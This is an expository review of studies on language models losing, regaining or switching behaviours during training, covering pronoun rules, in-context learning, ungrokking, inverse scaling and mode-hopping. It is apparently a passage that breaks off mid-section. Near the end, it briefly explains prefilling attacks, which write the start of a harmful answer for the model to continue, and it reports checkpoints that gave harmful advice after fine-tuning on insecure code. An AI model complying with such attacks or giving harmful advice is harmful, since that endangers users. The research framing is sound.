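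A simpler count of adjacent words fits the results better. It gives a ratio of 0.46 for the pronoun rule and 0.50 for a related rule about "himself" and "herself", which the web models also lost. No other rule had a ratio below 1 in either text. But Li and Sreedhar tried this count only after the first one failed, so it needs to be tested on new data. They trained models with three more seeds for a replication but had not looked at the results when they published.

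### Displacement or erasure

If the rule was displaced, the model can still handle the sentence type but now favours a competing pattern, whereas erasure would leave it unable to handle the sentence type at all. Li and Sreedhar argue that the rule was displaced, mainly because accuracy on the agreement items stayed high.

This control is limited because the correct answer to every agreement item is "he", so a model that always prefers "he" gets them all right without using the name. Li and Sreedhar's count-based baseline shows this. It used counts of word pairs from the web text and scored 0.00 on the conflict items and 1.00 on the agreement items, the same pattern as the collapsed model. The control does rule out a general breakdown in which the model chooses pronouns at random, but it can't show that the model still associates names with gender.

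The second piece of evidence is the margin between "she" and "he" after girls' names. In two of the three runs on the full web text, the average margin crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000. Both crossings came before the learning rate began to fall at step 3,080, so that fall did not trigger them. The third run's margin moved in the same direction, but the run was excluded because its smoothed margin never reached the preset minimum of 0.5.

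Forced-choice accuracy depends on the sign of the margin, so accuracy and the margin have to change at about the same time on similar prompts, and their close timing adds little information. The size of the margins is more useful. At their best checkpoints, the three web runs had margins between 1.1 and 1.9, while the TinyStories runs had margins between 13.8 and 22.3, so the web models never had more than a weak preference for "she".

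After seeing these results, Li and Sreedhar divided the "she" logit minus the "he" logit into two parts, one from the current token's embedding (its initial vector) and one from what the layers add. The embedding's part stayed near zero in every run. The layers' part became negative in all three web runs, ending at −1.6, −0.4 and −1.5, but ended between +8 and +14 in the TinyStories runs. The change therefore came from the layers' processing. However, the layers' part also includes any general preference for "he" that they add regardless of the name.

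They then tested whether the name's gender could be read from the final layer at the position where the model predicts the pronoun. They averaged the vectors for girls' names and for boys' names in one sentence frame, and classified vectors from another frame by the nearer average. Chance accuracy is 0.5. On TinyStories, accuracy was about 0.94 from step 500 onward. On web text, it peaked at 0.74 around step 175, before the model had learned the rule, and ended at 0.56.

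Li and Sreedhar conclude that the collapsed model no longer delivers the name's gender to that position. If the rule were intact but overridden by a stronger preference for "he", the gender should still be readable there, so "displacement" in their sense doesn't mean that the complete rule is still present. The method could have missed a weak signal, so it doesn't prove that the information is gone.

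A further difficulty is that gender was almost as hard to read while the model was answering correctly. The web models scored only 0.50 to 0.64 during that period, so the method may not detect the signal they were using. Alternatively, some of the early right answers may have come from a temporary preference for "she" after any name. Accuracy on the agreement items was still rising as accuracy on the conflict items fell, as would happen if the models shifted from "she" towards "he".

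The classifier doesn't exclude this. It counts the rule as learned once accuracy on conflict items reaches 0.8, and checks only that accuracy on agreement items ends high and close to its peak. A better test would require the model to answer both kinds of item correctly at the same checkpoints. The criterion for late reversals in the previous section needs the same condition.

### Removing and adding evidence

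To test support frequency directly, Li and Sreedhar edited the training text and trained new models on each version. In TinyStories, they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names at three rates, leaving everything else the same.

| Share of "she" changed | Evidence for the rule against "he" | Mean final margin | Runs that kept the rule | Runs displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.91 | +3.68 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
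| 43.7% | 1.04 | +0.27 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 64.5% | 0.49 | −0.38 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 100% | 0.02 | −2.99 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The third row doesn't count as a scored result because in two of its three runs the models also did worse on unrelated tests. In the other rows, the margin still falls as more of the evidence is reversed.

They repeated the test with the choice between "a" and "an". TinyStories has 485,862 cases of "an" before a word beginning with a vowel and 20,731 cases of "a" there. If a share *p* of the first group is changed, the ratio of evidence for the rule to evidence against it becomes

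(1 − p) × 485,862 / (20,731 + p × 485,862)

| Share of "an" changed | Evidence ratio | Mean final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

This is the best evidence that the balance of examples matters, since all the runs used the same underlying text and the pronoun, negation and past-tense tests stayed within 0.05 of their original scores. But two of the five predictions for this experiment failed. Li and Sreedhar had wrongly expected the rule to survive at 50% and the agreement items to fail at the highest rate.

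At the highest rate, the edited text always has "a" before a vowel, so the model correctly learned to write "a". Its accuracy on the standard rule never rose above 0.16, so this result doesn't show a model losing a rule it had learned. The intermediate rates are better evidence of reversals, because Li and Sreedhar report that at 66.7% the model learned the standard rule and then lost it.

In the pronoun runs at 100%, almost no evidence for "she" after girls' names remained in the training text, yet the best checkpoints of the three runs scored 0.75, 1.00 and 1.00 on the 12 conflict items. The models may have used indirect evidence, such as "her", or the best checkpoints may have scored well by chance. Either way, a high score at a single checkpoint is poor evidence that a model learned the rule from names followed by "she".

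Li and Sreedhar then tried to save the rule on web text. They added documents in which "she" followed girls' names and "he" followed boys' names, and removed an equal amount of neutral text. The four doses ranged from 0.01 to 3 times the support frequency in TinyStories. None of the 12 runs recovered the rule. The average margin ended slightly positive (+0.16) at a dose of 1, but was negative again at a dose of 3. One run at a dose of 1 ended with 0.92 on the conflict items but failed the agreement items, so it probably preferred "she" in general.

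Because the extra documents were spread evenly, about a third of them arrived after the collapse. To test whether timing was the problem, Li and Sreedhar put all of them into the first 2,400 steps in three runs and into the last 1,600 steps in another three. Neither schedule worked, although in one of the early runs accuracy reached 1.00 while the extra documents were arriving and fell again after they stopped.

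They conclude that destroying a rule is easy and restoring it is hard. But the two experiments aren't mirror images:

- Removal took place in TinyStories and restoration in web text.
- Removal changed the evidence about the names used in the test. Restoration added evidence about different names, so the model had to generalise from them to the tested ones.
- Removal turned supporting examples into counterexamples, whereas restoration left the existing counterexamples in place.

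The added sentences used different names from the test so that the model couldn't pass by memorising them. For the added names, "she" outnumbered "he" by 3,565 to 1 at a dose of 1, about 450 times the ratio in TinyStories. The ratio for the tested names did not change. The experiment therefore shows that a large amount of evidence about some names didn't preserve the rule for others, but it doesn't show that the loss is irreversible. A closer test of irreversibility would change "he" to "she" after the tested girls' names in the web text, or resume training on TinyStories from a collapsed checkpoint.

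### The same test on public models

Li and Sreedhar also ran the pronoun test on checkpoints of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the OLMo family. All six learned the rule early. The smaller Pythia models later lost it, and the smallest fell furthest, but models with 410 million weights or more did not collapse. The rank correlation between size and how well the rule survived was 0.894.

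In the models that lost the rule, accuracy on the agreement items stayed at or near its maximum throughout. This is better evidence than the web runs provide, because a general preference for "she" can't explain high scores on both kinds of item early in training. A growing preference for "he" could still explain the pattern later in training.

Two of the four predictions about public models failed. The fall in Pythia-70M missed its predicted threshold by 0.008, and a prediction about borderline cases was also wrong. The bigger uncertainty is what caused the pronoun result, which could be part of a wider decline. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy fell late in training in small Pythia models and, as with the pronoun collapse, the 410-million-weight model didn't show it. Pythia-70M also loses some of its copying heads late in training. Li and Sreedhar didn't test the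 cause by editing the training text of any public model. The repeated Pythia runs at 70 million and 160 million weights would at least show whether the collapse recurs with other seeds.

*Natural Ungrokking*, a workshop paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, gives good evidence that more counterexamples weaken a rule. Its causal experiments cover one model size. Its proposed frequency law and its claim that restoring a rule is harder than removing it both need further tests.

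### In-context learning that fades

Earlier research had found that a model can lose an ability while its training loss keeps falling. The ability was in-context learning, or working out a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a label. After eight of these pairs, the model had to label a ninth character.

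Three of the eight pairs showed the same kind of character as the final character, so the model could answer by copying their label. Each kind of character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead store the labels in its weights. To find out which it did, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each test sequence. Only a model that used the examples in the prompt could beat 50%.

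Accuracy on this test rose above chance and then slowly declined, while the model came to rely more on stored labels. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so it missed the decline. Making the models deeper didn't prevent the decline. Using more kinds of character delayed it, and so did making some kinds much more common than others, as some words are in ordinary language.

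The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights similar to weight decay. At moderate strength, it prevented the decline for as long as the experiments ran. Weight decay helped when applied to the parts more likely to store labels, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Singh and colleagues took this as early evidence that the two strategies compete for space in the network, though they didn't test large language models.

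*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), traced the change in a two-layer model. The strategy that took over used what the model had stored about each character, but only to choose among the labels in the prompt. When the labels of the two examples were swapped, the model followed the prompt early in training and later followed the labels it had learned from the training data.

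Both strategies used the same second layer, but the heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. Sharing this layer also helped in-context learning to appear. A new model learned slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but quickly when given the second layer from the end of training.

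In another of the 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues first trained models on data that only the mixed strategy could solve, then switched them to data that either that strategy or in-context learning could solve. In-context learning appeared for a while in models switched early, but never in those switched late. An established competing strategy can therefore prevent an ability from appearing, which makes Li and Sreedhar's failed restoration more plausible, although the task is very different.

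The decline was also preventable. In-context learning persisted when one of the examples in the prompt contained the exact image to be labelled, which made copying more reliable. In a 12-layer model, the same change preserved in-context learning throughout training.

A newer explanation doesn't need competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied prompts containing *L* pairs of inputs and outputs, generated by a hidden vector β with *d* numbers:

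y = β · x + noise

Training uses a fixed set of these vectors. The best strategy for the training data is to work out which of them produced the examples. For a new vector it is better to estimate β directly from the examples. Turnbull and Simon analysed a simple type of learner with fixed features, which picks up simple patterns before complex ones. It starts by using the average training vector, μ. With more data, its estimate becomes approximately

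μ + L / (L + d + 1) × (β − μ)

With 16 examples and 8 dimensions, the learner's estimate is 64% of the way from the average to the true vector, so it does fairly well on new tasks. With more data, it learns finer details of the training set, and its estimates move towards the nearest training vector. It then does worse on new tasks, even though its training error keeps falling.

The researchers tested the idea on 12-layer transformers trained on 256 vectors. They adjusted the set to remove one of those finer statistical details, its kurtosis (how heavy the tails of a distribution are), without changing the number of tasks. The models then kept handling new tasks throughout training. This supports the explanation for linear regression, the only kind of task the researchers studied.

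The explanation doesn't easily apply to the pronoun rule. There, the model went from choosing a pronoun based on the name to generally preferring "he", which is the simpler pattern. A learner that moves from simple patterns to complex ones should do the opposite.

### Grokking and ungrokking

The name "natural ungrokking" comes from research on small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic. In grokking, a network first gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. After much more training, it begins to get the new ones right as well. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), explains this as competition between a memorising mechanism, which the network learns quickly, and a general one, which it learns slowly. Training minimises

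prediction loss + α × ½ × (size of the weights)²

The second term is weight decay, which favours whichever mechanism produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, but the general mechanism's weights don't need to grow. Above a critical number of examples, the general mechanism therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does, and it eventually takes over.

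Varma and colleagues predicted that the process could be reversed. They took a network that had learned the general solution and continued training it on a dataset smaller than the critical size. The network went back to memorising, and its accuracy on new examples fell, which they called ungrokking. A change in the training data caused ungrokking, whereas the pronoun rule and in-context learning disappeared while the source of the data stayed the same.

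| | Pronoun rule | In-context learning | Ungrokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | same text source throughout | same kind of sequences throughout | cut to a smaller set |
| What the model loses | choosing a pronoun from the name | following examples in the prompt | right answers to new problems |
| What replaces it | the more common pronoun | labels stored in the weights | memorised answers |
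| Weight decay | none in the web runs | adding it helped the ability last | part of the explanation |

Grokking is also harder to define in language-model pretraining. Muckatira and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict text has no separate training and test examples for a particular grammatical rule, so they divide phrases into seen and unseen. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* applies the term to large models trained on most of their text only once, and looks for a delay between memorising the text and improving on benchmarks.

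Weight decay can't explain why models trained on web text lost the pronoun rule, because those runs didn't use it. Repeating them with weight decay would show whether it helps the pronoun rule last, as regularisation did for in-context learning.

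## Declines and sudden switches in larger models

The smaller Pythia models lost the pronoun rule late in training, while those with 410 million weights or more kept it. On some other tests, the largest models' scores fall furthest. Researchers first noticed this when they compared finished models of different sizes. They use the term "inverse scaling" for tasks on which larger models, or models trained with more computation, do worse even though they predict text better.

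McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, asked whether a single model can also get worse at a task as it is trained on more text. They say theirs was the first study to find an example.

### Twelve tasks on eight Pythia models

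Michaelov and Bergen used the ten prize-winning multiple-choice tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They tested all eight original Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints, after about 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 300 billion tokens. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. In the second version of TruthfulQA, which has several right options, the total probability of the right options had to exceed that of the wrong ones.

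This gave 64 scores per task, to which they fitted

accuracy ≈ a + b₁S + b₂T + b₃ST

where S is the logarithm of model size and T the logarithm of tokens read, both standardised. When T rises by one unit, accuracy changes by b₂ + b₃S, so a negative b₃ means that accuracy falls faster, or rises more slowly, in larger models. The table gives the t-values of b₂ and b₃, which are the estimates divided by their standard errors. They measure how consistent a trend is, which isn't the same as how large it is.

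| Task | Tempting wrong answer | Proposed cause | t for training text | t for text × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several right options | a popular misconception | imitation | −23.89 | −12.02 |
| TruthfulQA, one right option | a popular misconception | imitation | −11.45 | −2.97 |
| Memo Trap | the usual ending of a famous phrase | memorised text | −11.34 | −9.71 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | the next item in a pattern | easier task | −9.58 | −6.37 |
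| Hindsight Neglect | judging a bet by its outcome | misleading examples | −4.69 | −2.88 |
| Repetitive Algebra | the answer to the latest example | misleading examples | −2.11 | −1.00 |
| Redefine | a symbol's usual meaning | memorised text | −0.79 | −1.53 |
| Resisting Correction | the text with its error corrected | memorised text | +5.63 | −1.89 |
| Modus Tollens | a common logical mistake | imitation | −2.13 | −1.50 |
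| Sig Figs | rounding to decimal places | easier task | −0.74 | −1.46 |
| NeQA | ignoring the word "not" | easier task | −0.08 | +2.45 |
| Into the Unknown | repeating known information | easier task | +2.04 | +0.02 |

On the first five tasks, accuracy fell with training, and it fell further in larger models. Both effects remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Pythia-12B also declined on the next three tasks, which brings Michaelov and Bergen's count to eight. The evidence for those three is weaker because it comes from the curves of only the largest one or two models. On Resisting Correction, accuracy rose with training overall, and only Pythia-12B declined.

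The regression treats the 64 scores as independent, although eight came from each training run, so the evidence looks stronger than it is. There is also only one run per size, so a decline in one model may be peculiar to that model, as Michaelov and Bergen acknowledge. Since all twelve tasks were already known for inverse scaling with size, the results don't show how common declines are among tasks in general.

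### Why more training can lower a score

One Memo Trap item asks for a quote ending in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening of a proverb that usually ends in "fonder", "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that hasn't learned the proverb has little reason to prefer "fonder", and may choose "heavy" because the word has just appeared in the prompt. With more training, models rely on longer word sequences, and "fonder" becomes more probable. Unless the instruction's influence grows as much, the margin of "heavy" over "fonder" drops below zero. The model's loss on ordinary text can improve at the same time, because "fonder" is the usual ending there.

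McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this kind of failure can happen when memorised text outweighs the prompt, when the model imitates mistakes that people often make in writing, or when it does an easier task that resembles the real one. As an example of the last cause, a NeQA item asks what a beagle is not a type of, and a model that overlooks "not" answers "dog" instead of "pigeon".

The last cause is a set of correct but misleading examples. In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten bets, each labelled as a good or bad decision. All the good bets won and all the bad ones lost. The final question is about someone who won a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The bet was still a bad decision, but a model that follows the pattern in the examples will call it a good one.

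McKenzie and colleagues inferred these causes from the tasks and the scores, and didn't edit any training text to test them. The causes also don't predict which tasks decline on Pythia, since each of the four applies to at least one task with a clear decline and at least one without.

A falling score doesn't always mean that a model has lost an ability. On Hindsight Neglect, the weakest models in the contest scored about 50%, as they would by guessing, and stronger ones scored well below that. A model that moves from guessing to consistent errors has learned the misleading pattern but never had the right method, so its decline isn't a late reversal, which requires a sustained run of right answers first. Pattern Match Suppression raises the same problem, because small models may have broken the pattern only because they hadn't noticed it. Michaelov and Bergen report average accuracy, so their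 results don't show how many individual items went from reliably right to reliably wrong. The best candidate for a real loss in their results is Resisting Correction, where Pythia-12B was among the best models before its score fell.

McKenzie and colleagues also tracked eight Anthropic models during training, with between 1.6 million and 51.5 billion weights. They scored each model at 15 checkpoints, from 34 million to 400 billion tokens. Performance on Hindsight Neglect, NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression declined at every model size. On Pattern Match Suppression, accuracy dropped sharply at around 1 billion tokens in all but the smallest model. If Pythia had a drop that early, Michaelov and Bergen would have missed it, because their first checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens. On Memo Trap, Redefine and Repetitive Algebra, the larger Anthropic models improved before they declined, which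 is closer to a late reversal.

Accuracy on Modus Tollens flipped several times during training at every model size. The right answer to every item is "Yes", so a slight change in a model's general preference between "Yes" and "No" can move accuracy from 100% to 0%. Including items whose answer is "No" would have shown whether the models' logical reasoning changed or only this preference.

### Whether declines turn upward again

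Inverse scaling with model size sometimes reverses in even larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the prize tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM, the largest of which used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Accuracy followed a U-shape on six of the eleven tasks, falling and then rising as model size increased. It fell overall on four tasks and rose throughout on one. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the tasks.

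| Task | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, that medium-sized models can do the easier one and so give the wrong answer, and that large models can ignore the easier task. They call this explanation speculative. The recovery is also incomplete on Memo Trap, Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, where the largest model still does worse than the smallest. The smallest PaLM was trained on only 40 billion tokens, against 780 billion for the other three, so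 the first drop in each row reflects more training as well as greater size.

Accuracy also depends on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each item, the largest model's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 57.8% on Memo Trap and from 0.1% to 24.4% on Pattern Match Suppression. So a wrong preference under the original prompt doesn't prove that the model can't do the task. Newer models do much better on some of these tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), every model scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra.

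These comparisons involve finished models, and there is little evidence of a similar upturn during training. The clearest case is Resisting Correction, on which most of the Anthropic models got worse and then improved sharply at around 1 billion tokens. This happened so early that it looks more like an initial dip than the recovery of an established ability. In the largest of these models, accuracy rose and fell again near the end of training. McKenzie and colleagues describe no such recovery for Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap or Pattern Match Suppression. Pythia's training stops at 300 billion tokens, so its declines might have reversed with more text.

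### Six tests on OLMo-3 and Apertus

OLMo-3 and Apertus provide a much longer record, because their developers trained them on trillions of tokens. Wen and colleagues tested OLMo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. They released their results as a blog post in May 2026 and as a paper in September. Neither version names a journal or conference, so the work may not have been peer-reviewed.

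Their six tests cover 27 datasets, and five of the tests pit a right answer against a tempting wrong one.

| Test | Example | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | the prompt's examples label good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive"; label a new good review | negative | positive |
| Repeated answers | several algebra problems all have the answer 83; solve −25 = −41 + a | 16 | 83 |
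| Answers in sequence | the answers to 32 sums run from 1 to 32; work out 68 − 62 | 6 | 33 |
| Surprising facts | does silver conduct electricity better than copper? | true | false |
| Trick questions | a bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball; what does the ball cost? | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Linked biography | about 90 facts about an unnamed person, such as the name of Hitler's dog; who was the person's doctor? | Theo Morell | none specified |

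Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers on the first five tests, and for the sixth they graded answers that the model wrote.

The most striking result is on the sums with answers in sequence, where OLMo-3-32B got 81% right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each change took at most 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the model had already been trained on. The test has 494 items, so about 400 answers went from right to wrong, and a similar number then went from wrong to right.

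A small or unlucky sample can't explain a swing of that size. If the items were independent, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points. The reported scores are also averages over four random choices of examples for the prompt, so an average of 0% means that the model scored 0% with all four. But the items aren't independent, because 33 is the tempting answer to every one of them. The change in behaviour is real, but hundreds of answers may have flipped together because the model became slightly more likely to continue the count.

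The biography test also produced large swings. From 2 trillion tokens onward, OLMo-3-32B identified Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required further facts about him ranged from 20% to 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The test has only five questions per person, each answered 200 times, so a single question that goes from always wrong to always right raises the score by 20 points. A large swing can therefore reflect changed answers to only a few questions.

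The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model switched less on some tests because it rarely got the right answer. Its accuracy on a letter-counting task stayed near 0% throughout training, and it mostly gave the intuitive wrong answer to two of the three trick questions. The 32-billion-parameter model was right more often but less consistently. When Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy against training computation instead of tokens, the larger models no longer had an advantage.

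Switches also affected what models learned from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure computer code, then asked them for unrelated advice. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers, and others became slightly less likely.

### What widely spaced checkpoints miss

The conclusion about the sums depends entirely on which of the three checkpoints a researcher happens to score.

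| Checkpoints scored, in trillions of tokens | What the model appears to do |
|---|---|
| 2.17 and 2.21 | keep a stable ability |
| 2.17 and 2.19 | lose an ability late in training |
| 2.19 and 2.21 | learn an ability suddenly |
| 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 | fail temporarily and recover |

Many studies leave much wider gaps between checkpoints. Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens. If evenly spaced, these would be about 50 billion tokens apart, not the 20 billion they give, and a failure as short as this one could fall between two of them. The OLMo-3 checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) jump from step 512,000 to step 1,024,000, which skips more than a third of the main training stage. Checkpoints this far apart can be enough to compare broad stages of learning, but they can't establish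 that a behaviour was stable between them.

The same limitation applies to the Pythia search. Michaelov and Bergen scored nothing between steps 64,000 and 128,000, so they could have missed recoveries during some of the declines they found. In Wen and colleagues' data, short episodes are harder to detect in Apertus, which has just over 40 public checkpoints, than in OLMo-3, which has hundreds.

The episode at 2.19 trillion tokens would not count as a late reversal under the rule given earlier, which requires five wrong checkpoints in a row and no later recovery. It involved only one bad checkpoint, between two good ones. A researcher whose data ended at 2.19 trillion tokens could easily have mistaken it for a late reversal.

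### How far the checks rule out noise

Wen and colleagues first checked whether the models were unstable on all tasks. On ten ordinary datasets, including reviews with their correct labels, accuracy changed smoothly. This rules out a general breakdown, such as a damaged checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the logits were steadier on ordinary tasks than on the conflict tests. If a model favours the right answer by a wide margin, that margin can fluctuate considerably without changing accuracy. On the conflict tests, the same fluctuation could push the margin past zero and change the answer. A closer comparison would use ordinary questions on which the model is almost undecided.

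The second check was to score probabilities instead of accuracy, and the switches remained. Because probabilities change steeply near a tie between answers, Wen and colleagues would need to plot the margins to show how abruptly the model changed.

For the third check, they restored the optimizer's state at a saved checkpoint and trained the model for one more step on randomly chosen text. The answer probabilities barely moved, even with a learning rate of 0.01, so the model doesn't flip back and forth with every update. But 20 billion tokens would take 2,500 steps even at 8 million tokens per step, about four times Pythia's batch size, so the check can't rule out slower fluctuations over hundreds or thousands of updates. Those fluctuations might still be a normal part of optimisation.

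Finally, they averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints from the unstable part of the curve. This made the switches smaller but didn't eliminate them. Nishida and colleagues similarly found that averaging reduced the flipping of individual answers. If the checkpoints had been scattered around one good solution, averaging should have helped more. The published result covers only OLMo-3-32B on the tests with answers in sequence.

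Together, the checks make scoring errors an unlikely explanation for the switches. The models may still have given competing answers nearly equal probability on these prompts, so that ordinary changes in the weights were enough to switch the answer repeatedly.

### Limited capacity and recent data

Wen and colleagues call the switching "mode-hopping". They propose that general mechanisms, which work out the task, compete with shallow ones, which copy surface patterns, for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text influences which ones win. The blog post says that this text "decides" the outcome, and the paper's introduction makes the same claim, but the abstract says only that it "may decide".

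The best evidence for the role of data is an experiment in which Wen and colleagues resumed training OLMo-3-32B from an intermediate checkpoint on three selections of text. With randomly chosen text, the model kept switching on the sums. It settled on the tempting answer when trained on text from stretches of the original run that had favoured copying, and on the right answer when trained on text from stretches that had favoured calculation. Because the experiment changed the training data directly, it is better evidence about causes than the original curves. But Wen and colleagues describe it as preliminary, and it covers one starting checkpoint and one test. They also don't identify what in the text made the difference.

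The explanation has to account for how similar the stretches of text were. Wen and colleagues restricted the main analysis to general pretraining, where the text is randomly shuffled, so that changes in the mixture couldn't cause the switches. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a stretch of 20 billion tokens contains 20 million documents. A type that makes up 1% of the text appears about 200,000 times, and chance typically changes that number by only about 450, or 0.2%. The amount of each common type of text therefore varies very little between stretches. Either rare documents have a large effect, or the model is so close to undecided that small differences are enough to switch its answer.

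The evidence for competition over capacity is more indirect. Larger models chose the right answer more often, as they would if they had room for both kinds of mechanism, but larger models are better at most tasks anyway. Wen and colleagues didn't trace which parts of the model produced each answer. They tested whether general measures of the model's internal activity, such as how many independent directions its activations use, could predict good checkpoints. When they picked the best layer for each dataset, the best correlations for each measure averaged between 0.35 and 0.56 over 14 datasets, but even a random measure reached 0.4 this way. Good checkpoints could have either simple or complex activity by these measures, so the results don't support the common idea that simpler solutions generalise better.

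Despite the name "mode-hopping", the whole model does not seem to alternate between copying and reasoning, because a checkpoint that does badly on one dataset does not always do badly on similar ones. With flipped labels, the correlation between two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, was only 0.43, and the correlation between datasets about sentiment and datasets about topics was close to zero. Wen and colleagues suspect that IMDB's longer reviews contain more emotional words, which make the model more likely to give the usual label.

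The results for each collection of reviews correlated strongly with the results for a paraphrased version. A switch is therefore reproducible for a given kind of prompt, which is further evidence against random scoring errors. Many separate preferences seem to change at different times. Correlations were higher in the larger models, so these models' preferences may be more closely linked.

The tests also limit the conclusion. Wen and colleagues designed them to make a wrong answer attractive, which is a sensible way to expose copying but doesn't show how often preferences switch on ordinary prompts. Some items measure more than one thing. A model may call a surprising fact false because it sounds false, or because it never learned the fact. With flipped labels, the tempting answer correctly describes the review and counts as wrong only because the examples imply a different rule.

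### Choosing a checkpoint for further training

Developers usually start later training from the end of pretraining. Wen and colleagues tested whether their suite could identify a better starting point in OLMo-3-32B. They chose one checkpoint with consistently high scores, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one with consistently low scores, at 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same further training.

| Further training | Test afterwards | From 4.5 trillion tokens | From 4.9 trillion tokens |
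|---|---|---|---|
| Worked mathematics problems | GPQA, difficult science questions | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| General instructions, 2% of them about safety | resistance to prefilling attacks | 53% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. A model resists the attack if it still refuses.

The earlier checkpoint also did better on these two tests than several nearby checkpoints and the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining. Training beyond 4.5 trillion tokens improved results on material similar to the later training data, but not on these tests. Wen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, but abandoned it because the model's written reasoning quickly became too short.

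The choice of the two checkpoints was based on the suite, not on GPQA or the attacks, so a lucky peak on those tests doesn't explain the result. But with only two checkpoints, both outcomes would favour the chosen one a quarter of the time if the suite had no predictive value and the outcomes were independent. The 6.5-point difference on GPQA is also modest. It would be about two standard errors on a test with 400 questions, for example. The gap in resistance to attacks is much larger, but it comes from the same pair of checkpoints. A stronger test would score a few dozen checkpoints on the suite, give them all the same further training, and measure how well the suite scores predict the results after training.

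## What changes inside the model when its preference reverses

Scores from successive checkpoints show when a model's preference changed, but not which part of the model changed it. To find that part, researchers alter one part of a checkpoint, run the same prompt again and measure how far the margin moves. Dahiya and Blondin did this in detail for Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. They studied an early dip rather than a late reversal, but their work shows what a causal explanation of a changed preference requires.

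### The name task and its early dip

The name task, which researchers call indirect object identification, uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary" and the wrong one is the repeated name, "John". In all three models, forced-choice accuracy starts near 50%, falls well below that and then climbs almost to 100%.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
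|---|---|---|---|
| Step of the low point | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Forced-choice accuracy at the low point | 0.317 | 0.293 | 0.363 |
| Average margin at the low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Average margin at the end of training | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |

At the low point of the 160-million-weight model, the right name had a mean rank of 29.4 and the repeated name 14.9. The model was still getting better at predicting text in general. Its loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

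The dip also appeared in nine more training runs of the 160-million-weight model, from the PolyPythias collection. Three of these runs differed in the overall seed, three only in the order of the training data, and three only in the starting weights. Accuracy at the low point ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% and averaged 27.7%. The dip therefore doesn't depend on one particular data order or one set of starting weights.

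### Overwriting the model's state at one word

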